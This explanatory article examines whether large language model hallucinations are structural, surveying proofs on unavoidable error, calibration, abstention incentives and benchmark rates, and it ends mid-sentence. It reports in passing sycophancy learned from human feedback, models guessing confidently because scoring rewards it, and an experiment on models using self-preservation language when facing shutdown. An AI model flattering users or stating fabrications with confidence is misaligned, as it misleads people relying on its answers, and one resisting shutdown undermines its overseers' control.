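# Errors in large language models: whether hallucination is occasional or structural, and whether error correction can be built in

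## What the dispute is about

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting it. These programs sometimes produce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. None mentioned the Production Guild of Great Britain, which has those initials, and none said it did not know or asked for context.

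Many developers treat answers like these as faults whose rate can be lowered by better training and testing. Critics reply that the rate is not the core issue. Their reply combines three claims: that the same process produces true and false outputs and is not directed at truth, that small errors accumulate over a long piece of work, and that the system cannot reliably find and remove its errors. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and different evidence bears on each.

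### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

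No step in this loop looks anything up, unless developers attach a search tool or a store of documents.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the average of −log *p*(*x*), which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to text that people wrote. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text is not labeled as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a model can't infer a stranger's birthday from patterns.

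In post-training, developers use examples of good answers, ratings from people and rewards to turn the pretrained model from an autocomplete system into an assistant. This stage can introduce new faults. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns researchers about sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which results from training on human feedback.

An assistant can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was nearly the same, but the older model gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model was still wrong on about 54% of the questions it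 answered, compared with about 76% for the older one.

Sensible abstention depends on calibration, the agreement between probabilities and outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Pretrained models are fairly well calibrated by some measures. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on his work with Kalai, Santosh Vempala argues that post-training destroys this calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

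### Kinds of error

Writers often use "hallucination" for several kinds of mistake. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, for instance, applies the term to fluent output that is factually incorrect, fabricated or logically inconsistent. It helps to distinguish factual falsehoods, which conflict with the world; unfaithfulness, which conflicts with a document given to the model; and reasoning mistakes, in which the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

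An output can fail in one of these ways and pass in another. *New sources of inaccuracy* recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, so the answer was false even though it had a source. A summary of a contract that adds a true detail missing from the contract is unfaithful but not false. When a model counts three Ls in "SPELL", the error isn't caused by a missing document. A remedy for one kind of error may therefore leave the others unchanged, and a figure for one kind is poor evidence about the rest.

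### One process for true and false output

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Humans versus Machines* that language models err for a different reason than people, who say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think. He argues that the models do not distinguish truth from falsehood, and that a single process produces everything they write. Elsewhere he calls hallucinations "absolutely core to how LLMs work", because ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Grok all produce them. If only one of them did, the cause could plausibly be a bug.

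Andrej Karpathy, then a developer at OpenAI, gave a similar but much friendlier description. In a December 2023 note that Willison (2023) reposted, he wrote that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do". He said that prompts start a dream, and that people complain only when the dream goes somewhere factually wrong. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports his qualification, which people tend to leave out when they quote the line. He said that an assistant is more than the bare model and does have a hallucination problem, which developers can reduce with retrieved documents, tools and comparisons between several samples. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, makes much the same argument in CASMI's *The Hallucination Problem*. He says that a model picks likely words, so it is right when the likely words are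 also true, and that the remedy is to supply it with good facts.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater gave the idea its best-known label in a 2024 paper, "ChatGPT is bullshit". They use the word in a technical sense that goes back to Harry Frankfurt. Unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is and hides it, a bullshitter is indifferent to it. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes a popular version of the case, with the example of a lawyer who used ChatGPT for a legal brief in 2023 and received citations to cases that did not exist. On this argument, the invented cases were no anomaly, because the program was predicting what a citation looks like.

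But a model that is indifferent to truth can still be accurate, as a thermometer can. The question is then how much a model learns about the world while learning to predict words. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes two experiments that suggest it learns some. Charles Jin of MIT trained a model on small robot-control programs. By three-quarters of the way through training, it wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts, and a second program could read the simulated robot's position and direction from the model's internal state. Keyon Vafa of Harvard and coworkers trained another model on New York taxi journeys. It planned usable routes, but the street map they reconstructed from its internals contained flyovers and connections that Manhattan does not have, and it produced impossible routes when prompts included closures and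 diversions. Both models learned something real about their small worlds, but the taxi model learned only enough to handle ordinary prompts, which is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards prediction.

Calling every output a hallucination also makes the word useless for comparing models, since every model then hallucinates 100% of the time. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, define the term more narrowly, as false information that a language model outputs. Chris von Csefalvay, in *Just noise in the neurons*, would drop the psychological vocabulary altogether. He says that a language model that gives an incorrect answer is wrong in the same way as a regression model that misses the correct value.

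The claim that a model produces true and false answers by the same process is correct if it only means that the model generates both in the same way, but then it predicts very little. Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini pick tokens one after another, yet their error rates differ by a factor of three. The claim becomes testable if it is about what the process responds to. If nothing inside a model distinguishes its true answers from its false ones, the critics are right in a strong sense. An internal signal that separates the two across many topics and affects what the model writes next would count against them.

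### Errors that accumulate

Each new token a language model generates depends on all the earlier ones, including the wrong ones. sgeos (2026), in *A Speculative Neurosymbolic Blueprint for Truthful, Scientific, and Abstaining Machines*, a design sketch on a personal website, infers that an early error affects everything after it and that errors can accumulate. This is plausible but incomplete, because the same dependence allows a model to write "that was wrong" later and continue from the corrected version.

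The higher failure rate of long tasks is not enough to show that errors accumulate. Independent errors at a constant rate would produce the same pattern wherever every step has to be right. Better evidence would be an error rate per step that rises as the task goes on, with the difficulty of the steps held equal. The best evidence would come from an experiment that plants a mistake early in a task and compares what follows with an otherwise identical run without it. A constant error rate per step, or frequent repair of earlier errors, would count against the claim.

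### Finding and removing errors

Marcus also makes this claim, calling language models "incapable of fact-checking their own work". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes a narrower one. According to Communications of the ACM, he holds that even a system like OpenAI's o1, which backtracks when an intermediate step fails, cannot guarantee correct answers. He recommends combining language models with outside verifiers. AlphaProof, Google's system for Math Olympiad problems, works this way. Its model writes proofs in the formal language Lean, a checker rejects the faulty ones, and the model tries again until a proof passes. This method suits mathematics and program synthesis much better than open conversation, which has no such checker.

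The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows by bold guesses and the elimination of error. The physicist David Deutsch, who works in that tradition, comes close to the same claim when he discusses creativity. In *The Deutsch Files I*, a January 2024 interview, he talked about ChatGPT with Naval and co-host Brett Hall. He described creativity as a conjecture that usually fails, made by a mind that knows how to use the failure to make a better one, and added, "That's also something that's not in existing systems." He also recalled that ChatGPT had drawn the young Plato shirtless and failed to dress him after three or four further prompts. Deutsch was speaking about creativity, though, and about GPT-4. He complained about hallucinations and did not argue that they are a side issue. He said that nobody could rely on ChatGPT "even slightly", although he used it many times a day.

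Testing whether error correction is "dependable" requires three measures: the share of its errors that a system catches, the share of correct answers it wrongly rejects, and the share of caught errors it replaces with correct answers. An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of the first two. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers fell from 30% to 20%, and its correct answers from 37% to 34%. (The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores by subtracting a score that penalises errors from accuracy.) So models from late 2025 could detect a good part of their factual errors without outside help, which is inconsistent with calling them "incapable".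 But they also missed many errors, and abstaining removes a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

It also matters whether the claim that error correction cannot be built in is about a model alone or a system that includes other tools. If models that recheck their own work make as many correct answers wrong as they fix, that supports the claim about models. A system that reliably corrects itself with a proof checker or a test suite would refute the claim about systems, but not the claim about models.

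### Errors as a measurable quantity

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, make the most developed case for the opposing view, describing hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". They found that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none, so developers who select models by accuracy favor models that guess.

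The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

When the researchers tried this on four leading models, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. The result shows that plainly telling models the penalty for an error doesn't stop them from answering too often, but it leaves open whether training them under that penalty would.

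*In Large Language Models We Trust*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that chip makers test for errors as they raise the clock speed and then publish a safe operating range. Hallucination makes this practice hard to apply to language models. A low average error rate is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which requests fall outside the safe range.

### What "structural" means

An error is structural if it follows from how a system is built or trained, so that it recurs until the design changes. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, a dominant type of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two alone. The prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it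 must give each ending the same probability after either prompt. If it gives "her mind" probability *q* and "his mind" the rest, it errs with probability 1 − *q* on the first prompt and *q* on the second, which averages to one half whatever *q* is. More training text cannot lower that average, but a model that uses the whole sentence can get both right.

So a structural error can be curable, since a redesign removed this one. It can also be rare. Models read tokens rather than letters, so they are bad at counting letters, but the resulting mistakes affect only users who ask for a count. Calling an error inevitable is a stronger claim than calling it structural, because it means that no design could avoid the error. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli make this stronger claim in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, based on a proof that no language model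 can learn every computable function. Kambhampati accepts the proof but finds it too broad to explain particular errors. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

The linguist Emily Bender said in an Associated Press report, republished by Fortune (2023), that the problem "isn't fixable" because of a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. Taken literally, this means that the problem is structural and that a different technology or a different use would avoid it.

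Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to the pretraining objective and to the scoring that guides later development. That makes it structural in the sense above, although they reject the word "inherent". Marcus also blames the design, but he disagrees with them about how much of it has to change. Kalai and colleagues would begin by changing how existing benchmarks are scored, while Marcus wants "new approaches based on different ideas".

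## What mathematics proves about unavoidable error

Whether language models must produce falsehoods is partly a mathematical question, and several researchers have tried to answer it with proofs. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the proofs concern different systems and use different definitions of error. Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli claim to have proved that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues deny that it is inevitable, although they proved that pretraining pushes a model towards certain errors.

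### Turning a text generator into a classifier

Any proof that language models make errors must account for models that never do. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that copies random passages from an error-free library. Kalai and his coauthors raise both cases in their September 2025 preprint from OpenAI. Pretraining doesn't produce such programs because it aims to match the probabilities of text in general, which they do poorly. The theorem therefore needs a term that measures how well a model matches those probabilities.

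The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*, with |*V*| and |*E*| for the number of each. Human writing follows some probability distribution *t* over these texts, and the training data are a finite sample from it. The proof assumes that *t* gives errors zero probability, which favors the model because real training data contain many errors. The model has its own distribution *p*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that *p* gives to *E*.

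Now imagine a pile of texts. Half of them come from *t*, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A classifier has to label each text valid or invalid. The language model can do this job without further training, by a simple rule: label a text valid if *p* gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and invalid otherwise. Let mis be the share of the pile that this rule labels wrongly. Kalai and colleagues proved that

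$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{mis} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total probability that *t* gives to them.

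The proof handles texts above and below the threshold separately. The rule wrongly labels every error above the threshold valid. Each of these errors adds 1/(2|*E*|) to mis, because errors make up half the pile and are all equally likely, and more than 1/|*E*| to err. So errors above the threshold contribute at least twice as much to err as to mis.

Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid texts that it labels invalid. Twice their contribution to mis equals the share of human writing that lies below the threshold. The share of the model's output below the threshold is within δ of that figure. Valid texts make up only a small part of this output, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because there are |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest are errors. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the inequality.

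An example about a birthday shows how tight the bound is. Suppose the training data never mention a person's birthday, and the only possible responses are the 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore labels every date invalid and is wrong about the valid half of the pile, so mis is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

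The result matters only if δ is small in practice. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, then multiplying all those probabilities by a constant would lower the average of −log *p*(*x*), which pretraining minimizes. Once training has settled, it should have removed any such gap, as long as the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Even a useless model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, so a small δ is a modest requirement.

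According to the OpenAI preprint, errors arise because developers fit the model to the distribution of language. The proof does not assume that the model is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, or that it predicts one word at a time. A different architecture with the same goal would therefore face the same inequality, although it might have a lower misclassification rate.

### Facts that appear only once

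The inequality shifts the question to how well any classifier could do. For facts that follow no pattern, that depends on how many facts the training data leave out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data alone. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the log. Turing's method estimates a 20 in 100 chance that the next bird belongs to an unlogged species. The idea is that each of those 20 birds would have been a new species if it had come last. Statisticians call the chance of seeing an unlogged species the missing mass.

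Kalai and colleagues apply this to what they call arbitrary facts. For each prompt *c*, such as a request for someone's birthday, chance picks one correct answer, independently of all the others. "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%, every learning algorithm produces a model with

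$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |*E*<sub>*c*</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to prompt *c*, and the 2 above it is the number of valid responses (the right answer and the abstention). The term with *N* allows for random variation in the sampling.

The result holds for every algorithm because the training data contain no information about the answers they omit. It is as if the missing birthdays were drawn at random after training. No classifier can do better than chance on them, so its expected misclassification rate there is one half. The main inequality doubles this rate, which gives the whole missing mass, the quantity that the singleton rate estimates.

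The usual example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With 364 wrong dates per person, the term for the number of answers lowers this bound by 0.55 percentage points. The sampling term can lower it much more, depending on the number of training examples. With a billion examples, it subtracts about 0.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model must err on at least 18.9% of prompts. With a million, it subtracts 11.8 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%. With ten thousand, the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. So "at least about 20%" is right for a very large set of facts but much too strong for a small one.

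The supplement also contains an upper bound. An efficient algorithm exists that is perfectly calibrated and has, again with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} \;+\; \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In the billion-example case this comes to just under 20%, so the two bounds are nearly equal. The algorithm memorizes every answer in the training data. When a prompt has no answer there, it abstains as often as human writers would and otherwise guesses at random.

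This algorithm is right about everyone whose birthday appears once, contrary to the common misreading that models hallucinate about those people. It errs on people whose birthdays never appear, and the number of people who appear once only indicates how common such cases are. The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people, so 20 of every 100 mentions of birthdays belong to someone whose birthday appears nowhere else.

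The bound is uninformative about facts that appear many times in the training data. Most country capitals do, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in 2024, in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate". Their theorem applies only to calibrated models and does not cover prompts or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues report that a later empirical study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirms the relationship between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration.

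### Invented references

The singleton bound does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, the reference to a book or article that doesn't exist. Authors want people to find their work, so a typical title appears on a personal page, in a curriculum vitae, on a publication server and in other papers' bibliographies. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet models have often invented references.

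Kalai and colleagues suggest that invented references result from a poorly fitting model. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data. They did not measure how often references appear in training text, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

The theory also covers errors from poor models. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that a given type of model can reach with any parameter values. Then err is at least 2 opt, minus the same two corrections. If opt is large, more data will not help. The trigram model had this problem with "her mind" and "his mind".

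In a more recent case, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" every time. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. If the two models had similar training data, as OpenAI's preprint assumes, then the better model avoided the error without new facts. Better models might also stop inventing references, but they could not work out a birthday that no document contains.

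### What abstention does to the bound

OpenAI's preprint argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are models that have had only pretraining. Its counterexample to the claim that all models must hallucinate is a question-and-answer database joined to a calculator. This program can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything outside its range.

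The theorem allows for such programs through δ. If "I don't know" is added as a valid response in the missing-birthday example, and human writers always give a date, then a program that always abstains puts all its probability on a response that human writers never give. This makes δ equal to 1, and the right-hand side of the inequality falls below zero. In general, a model that makes no errors about unlearnable facts must have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that finished assistants should be "poorly calibrated".

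That is not necessarily a defect, because δ only compares the model's output with human writing. Obituary writers know the dates they print. An assistant that has never seen those dates, and so abstains where an obituary would give one, has a large δ even if every confidence level it states is accurate.

Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text does not solve the problem by itself. The arbitrary-facts result holds however often human writers abstain. A calibrated model abstains on a question about as often as people do, but the questions people can't answer are not the same as the ones the model's data doesn't cover. Some step after pretraining has to make the model abstain on the questions its data doesn't cover, and scoring rules that reward guessing work against this.

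Avoiding errors can also reduce variety. The preprint cites work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who studied how well a program can learn from examples to produce valid strings of a language. For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid strings or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

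Hanneke and coauthors showed in 2018 that a learning algorithm can minimize hallucinations with a reasonable amount of data if an outside source, such as a person, checks whether its outputs are valid. Their method takes too much computation to be practical, but it shows that limits on learning from text alone need not apply to a system that receives corrections.

### The diagonal argument

"Hallucination is Inevitable", the 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, reaches a stronger conclusion through a different argument, which does not use probability. It represents the truth as a function *f* that gives every input one correct output, and counts any other output as a hallucination.

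The proof uses diagonalization, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that nobody can list all the real numbers. A model passes through a series of states as training proceeds. List the states as *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub> and so on, and list all possible inputs as *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub> and so on. Then choose the truth so as to defeat the list:

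- *f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) is any output that *h*<sub>1</sub> does not give for *s*<sub>1</sub>.
- *f*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) is any output that neither *h*<sub>1</sub> nor *h*<sub>2</sub> gives for *s*<sub>2</sub>.
- *f*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>) is any output that none of the first *k* states gives for *s*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Such an output always exists, because each step rules out only finitely many. State *h*<sub>1</sub> is then wrong about every input, *h*<sub>2</sub> about every input from *s*<sub>2</sub> onwards, and every state about infinitely many inputs. More training only moves the model further down the list. The same construction works for any list of models that a program can generate. A program could also compute *f*, so the result doesn't depend on truths that computers can't work out.

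*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) illustrates the construction with a hostile tester. The tester asks for 1 + 1, and the model answers 2. The tester says the answer is 3. After retraining, the model answers 3, and the tester says it is 4. When the model finally replies "I don't know", the tester marks that wrong too.

Kambhampati's objection that the proof is too broad to explain particular errors is a strong one. The construction applies equally to search engines, calculators, proof checkers and language models. It doesn't explain why models get birthdays wrong and capitals right, because its truths are chosen only to contradict the models.

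Bowen Xu raises three objections to the proof. First, an error that a tester creates by changing the answer isn't what people mean by hallucination. Second, many questions have several acceptable answers, and "I don't know" should not count as a false one. Third, the proof needs infinitely many inputs, but real models read and write texts of limited length, so a large enough training set could in theory contain every case.

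The point about length is correct but offers little practical reassurance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and no training set will cover them. The objection about abstention is more serious. If "I don't know" is always acceptable, then a program that always gives that answer makes no errors, and the theorem fails. The theorem does establish that no model can answer every question correctly in every conceivable world. This is a limit on what models can answer, which is different from hallucination in the sense of a confident falsehood.

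Computational difficulty sets a similar but more concrete limit. A well-encrypted message has a definite decryption, but training cannot give a model a practical way to find it without the key, though the model can still answer "I don't know."

### Infinitely many errors, very little probability

A model can be wrong about infinitely many inputs even if its users almost never see an error. Suppose users enter the first input on a list of all possible inputs half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. If the model is wrong about every input after the twentieth, a user will see an error only about once in a million questions.

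Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, distinguish the number of errors from their probability. They accept that nobody can eliminate every error over an infinite set of inputs, but show that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm make the probability of a hallucination negligible, even for the least favorable truth and distribution of inputs. They conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice result from the data or the algorithm, including the computation it requires, rather than from limits on computability.

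This answers the diagonal argument well, but it shows little about what developers can achieve. Suzuki and colleagues state that the right combination of data and algorithm exists "regardless of whether it is realistically preparable". A rough calculation illustrates how much text such data could require. If each mention is equally likely to be of anyone in a population, it takes an average of about 4.6 mentions per person to reduce the share never mentioned to 1%, and about 6.9 to reduce it to 0.1%. Real mentions are far less even, so covering obscure people requires much more text.

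The result is also compatible with the singleton bound. As the training data grow, more facts appear at least twice, so the singleton rate falls and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls too. Neither theorem implies that this happens quickly, and more text cannot supply a fact that nobody has written down, such as an unrecorded birthday.

### The open-world argument

The negligibility result assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Bowen Xu calls this the Closed World assumption (the term means something else in logic) and agrees that developers can make errors rare when it holds. But he argues that intelligent systems face an open world, where the set of tasks isn't fixed and the future may not resemble the past.

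He separates three sources of error. The world may change, as when the capital of China moved from Chang'an to Beijing, but he would call the resulting error outdated knowledge, not hallucination. A model may also misremember something in its training data, which developers can in principle correct because those data are finite. Finally, it may generalize wrongly to a case that the data don't cover. He considers these errors inevitable because several generalizations can fit the past equally well, and only later events can show which was right.

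For support he cites David Hume's argument that past experience can't guarantee predictions, and the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than another without assumptions about the problems it will face. He also argues that a system that abstained on everything outside its records would be useless, since it should be able to work out 1 × 2 from the rule that doubling a number means adding it to itself. He adds that a second model used to filter out the first one's errors would also make mistakes, because it too would have to generalize.

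Hume's point is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Xu's. It shows that nobody can guarantee a learner's future answers will be correct, but it doesn't prove that any will be wrong. It also gives no minimum error rate, and because it applies to every learner, including people, it can't explain why some models make more errors than others.

The reply about abstention also treats generalizing and abstaining as an all-or-nothing choice, but a system can generalize about arithmetic, where patterns hold, and abstain on strangers' birthdays, where they don't. The remark about filters is more useful. It rules out a perfect learned detector, but an imperfect one may still catch most errors, especially if it tends to fail on different cases from the model it checks.

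### The argument that incentives cannot supply grounding

Another group of critics rejects the statistical account. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that hallucination follows from the transformer architecture. In *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), they use this argument against OpenAI, contending that no change of incentives can remove the cause. Their argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

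Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument starts from the fact that a transformer, by construction, must always produce another token. But it doesn't always have to make a claim, because "I don't know" consists of tokens too. They concede this and call abstention a learned pattern of language. Having to produce another token therefore doesn't by itself explain false answers, since gpt-5-thinking-mini often abstained on SimpleQA.

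They also claim that a transformer represents relations between words but nothing in the world. They draw on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things through time, mood and practical concern. They say a transformer lacks these and works in a "flat" semantic space, where anything that sounds coherent can come next.

This is a philosophical interpretation, and the evidence for it is thin, mainly seven GPT-4 outputs, one for each of seven Heideggerian categories. In one, a man without an umbrella reaches for sunscreen because heavy rain is forecast. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 made such mistakes, or whether it made fewer where the theory predicts success. An experiment measured how often twelve models used the language of self-preservation when faced with shutdown, which is not a test of factual error.

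They also admit that current models are less likely to accept a prompt in which Aristotle learns from Galileo. They credit this to "scaffolds" around the transformer, including reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it is odd to treat it as external. If scaffolding explains every success and architecture every failure, no result could count against the theory. They do propose a fair test, which is to check whether base models' errors cluster where an answer depends on things like the order of events.

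They infer from the claim about representation that a transformer has no internal state corresponding to ignorance, so it cannot detect when it should abstain. The whole rebuttal depends on this step, and they assert it without proof. A low probability for a token is not the same as doubt about a fact, but some other internal pattern could still mark the questions a model can't answer. Only measurements inside models can settle that.

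Finally, they argue that training cannot fix the problem, citing their own experiments in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). They trained Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, on questions about American rivers, after replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know". After this training, only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, and it abstained in 63.7% of the cases where it should have. They then tested a different system, which retrieves facts from a structured database and uses a checking program, the Licensing Oracle, to block any claim the database doesn't support. This system gave no false answers to questions whose answers the database did not support.

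Ackermann and Emanuilov trained the model on examples and never rewarded abstentions or penalized errors, so their experiments don't test the claim about incentives. They used one small model and ran each condition once, so the result shows only that this method worked badly on this model. The checker's success shows that outside verification can work in a narrow domain, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

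*Incentives or Ontology?* also misinterprets the checker's perfect score for "abstention precision." It says the score means that every permitted answer was correct, but the experiment defined the measure as the share of abstentions that were appropriate. A system could get a perfect score by abstaining once, appropriately, and answering everything else falsely. The checker also got a perfect score on a separate measure of permitted answers, but that measure counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the database, and a language model had supplied about 15% of the database's attributes.

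The two sides disagree less than the rebuttal's title suggests. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe OpenAI's position as one about incentives and leave out its theorem on pretraining, which also traces errors to how developers build the model. That theorem doesn't assume that models have beliefs or knowledge, so the charge that OpenAI confuses statistics with knowledge doesn't affect it. The critics are right that rewards can't supply missing facts. The singleton bound implies this too, since no algorithm can recover a birthday that is missing from its data. But a reward might still teach a model to abstain instead of giving a false date, and none of the critics' arguments rules that out.

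### What a proof can settle about a deployed system

It is mathematically impossible to guarantee that a model trained on a finite body of text will correctly answer every factual question from memory. Users can expect a well-calibrated base model to give some false answers about details that appear only once in its training data, even if that data contains no mistakes. Better grammar or longer training on the same text would not change this.

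Proofs are much less useful for predicting how often a particular product will be wrong. The singleton bound applies to prompts that follow the same distribution as the training data, and users' questions may not. Many products can also search the web for facts that the training data lack. Post-training can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor could estimate δ by comparing samples of training text and model output, but the auditor would need access to the training data and the model's probabilities.

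In the birthday example, suppose the training data lack 20% of the answers, weighted by how often people ask for them. An ideal assistant would recall the other 80% and abstain on the missing 20%. Its δ would be 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate of 20%, so the bound permits an error rate of zero. The theorem also permits an assistant that invents a date every time it lacks one. No proof establishes which of these assistants a given training method will produce.

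These proofs also treat each response as a single event. They do not cover a system that writes a draft, tests it and revises it, or one that builds on its own earlier output for hours. Bowen Xu's remark about filters comes closest to covering such systems, but it is informal. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether errors accumulate over a long task and whether a model can find and repair them.

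## How often current models are wrong on benchmarks

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ more than tenfold. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had lowered the figure to 2% later that day, and had also lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes that gave a best estimate of performance. On AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis, Astra's reported hallucination rate was 51% or 54%.

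These hallucination rates could all be accurate, because testers ask different questions and divide the number of wrong outputs by different totals.

### What the rate is a share of

AA-Omniscience tests what models know without search or other tools. Its first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A language model wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, results page for the first version). Another language model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

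Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains gets zero. The hallucination rate is

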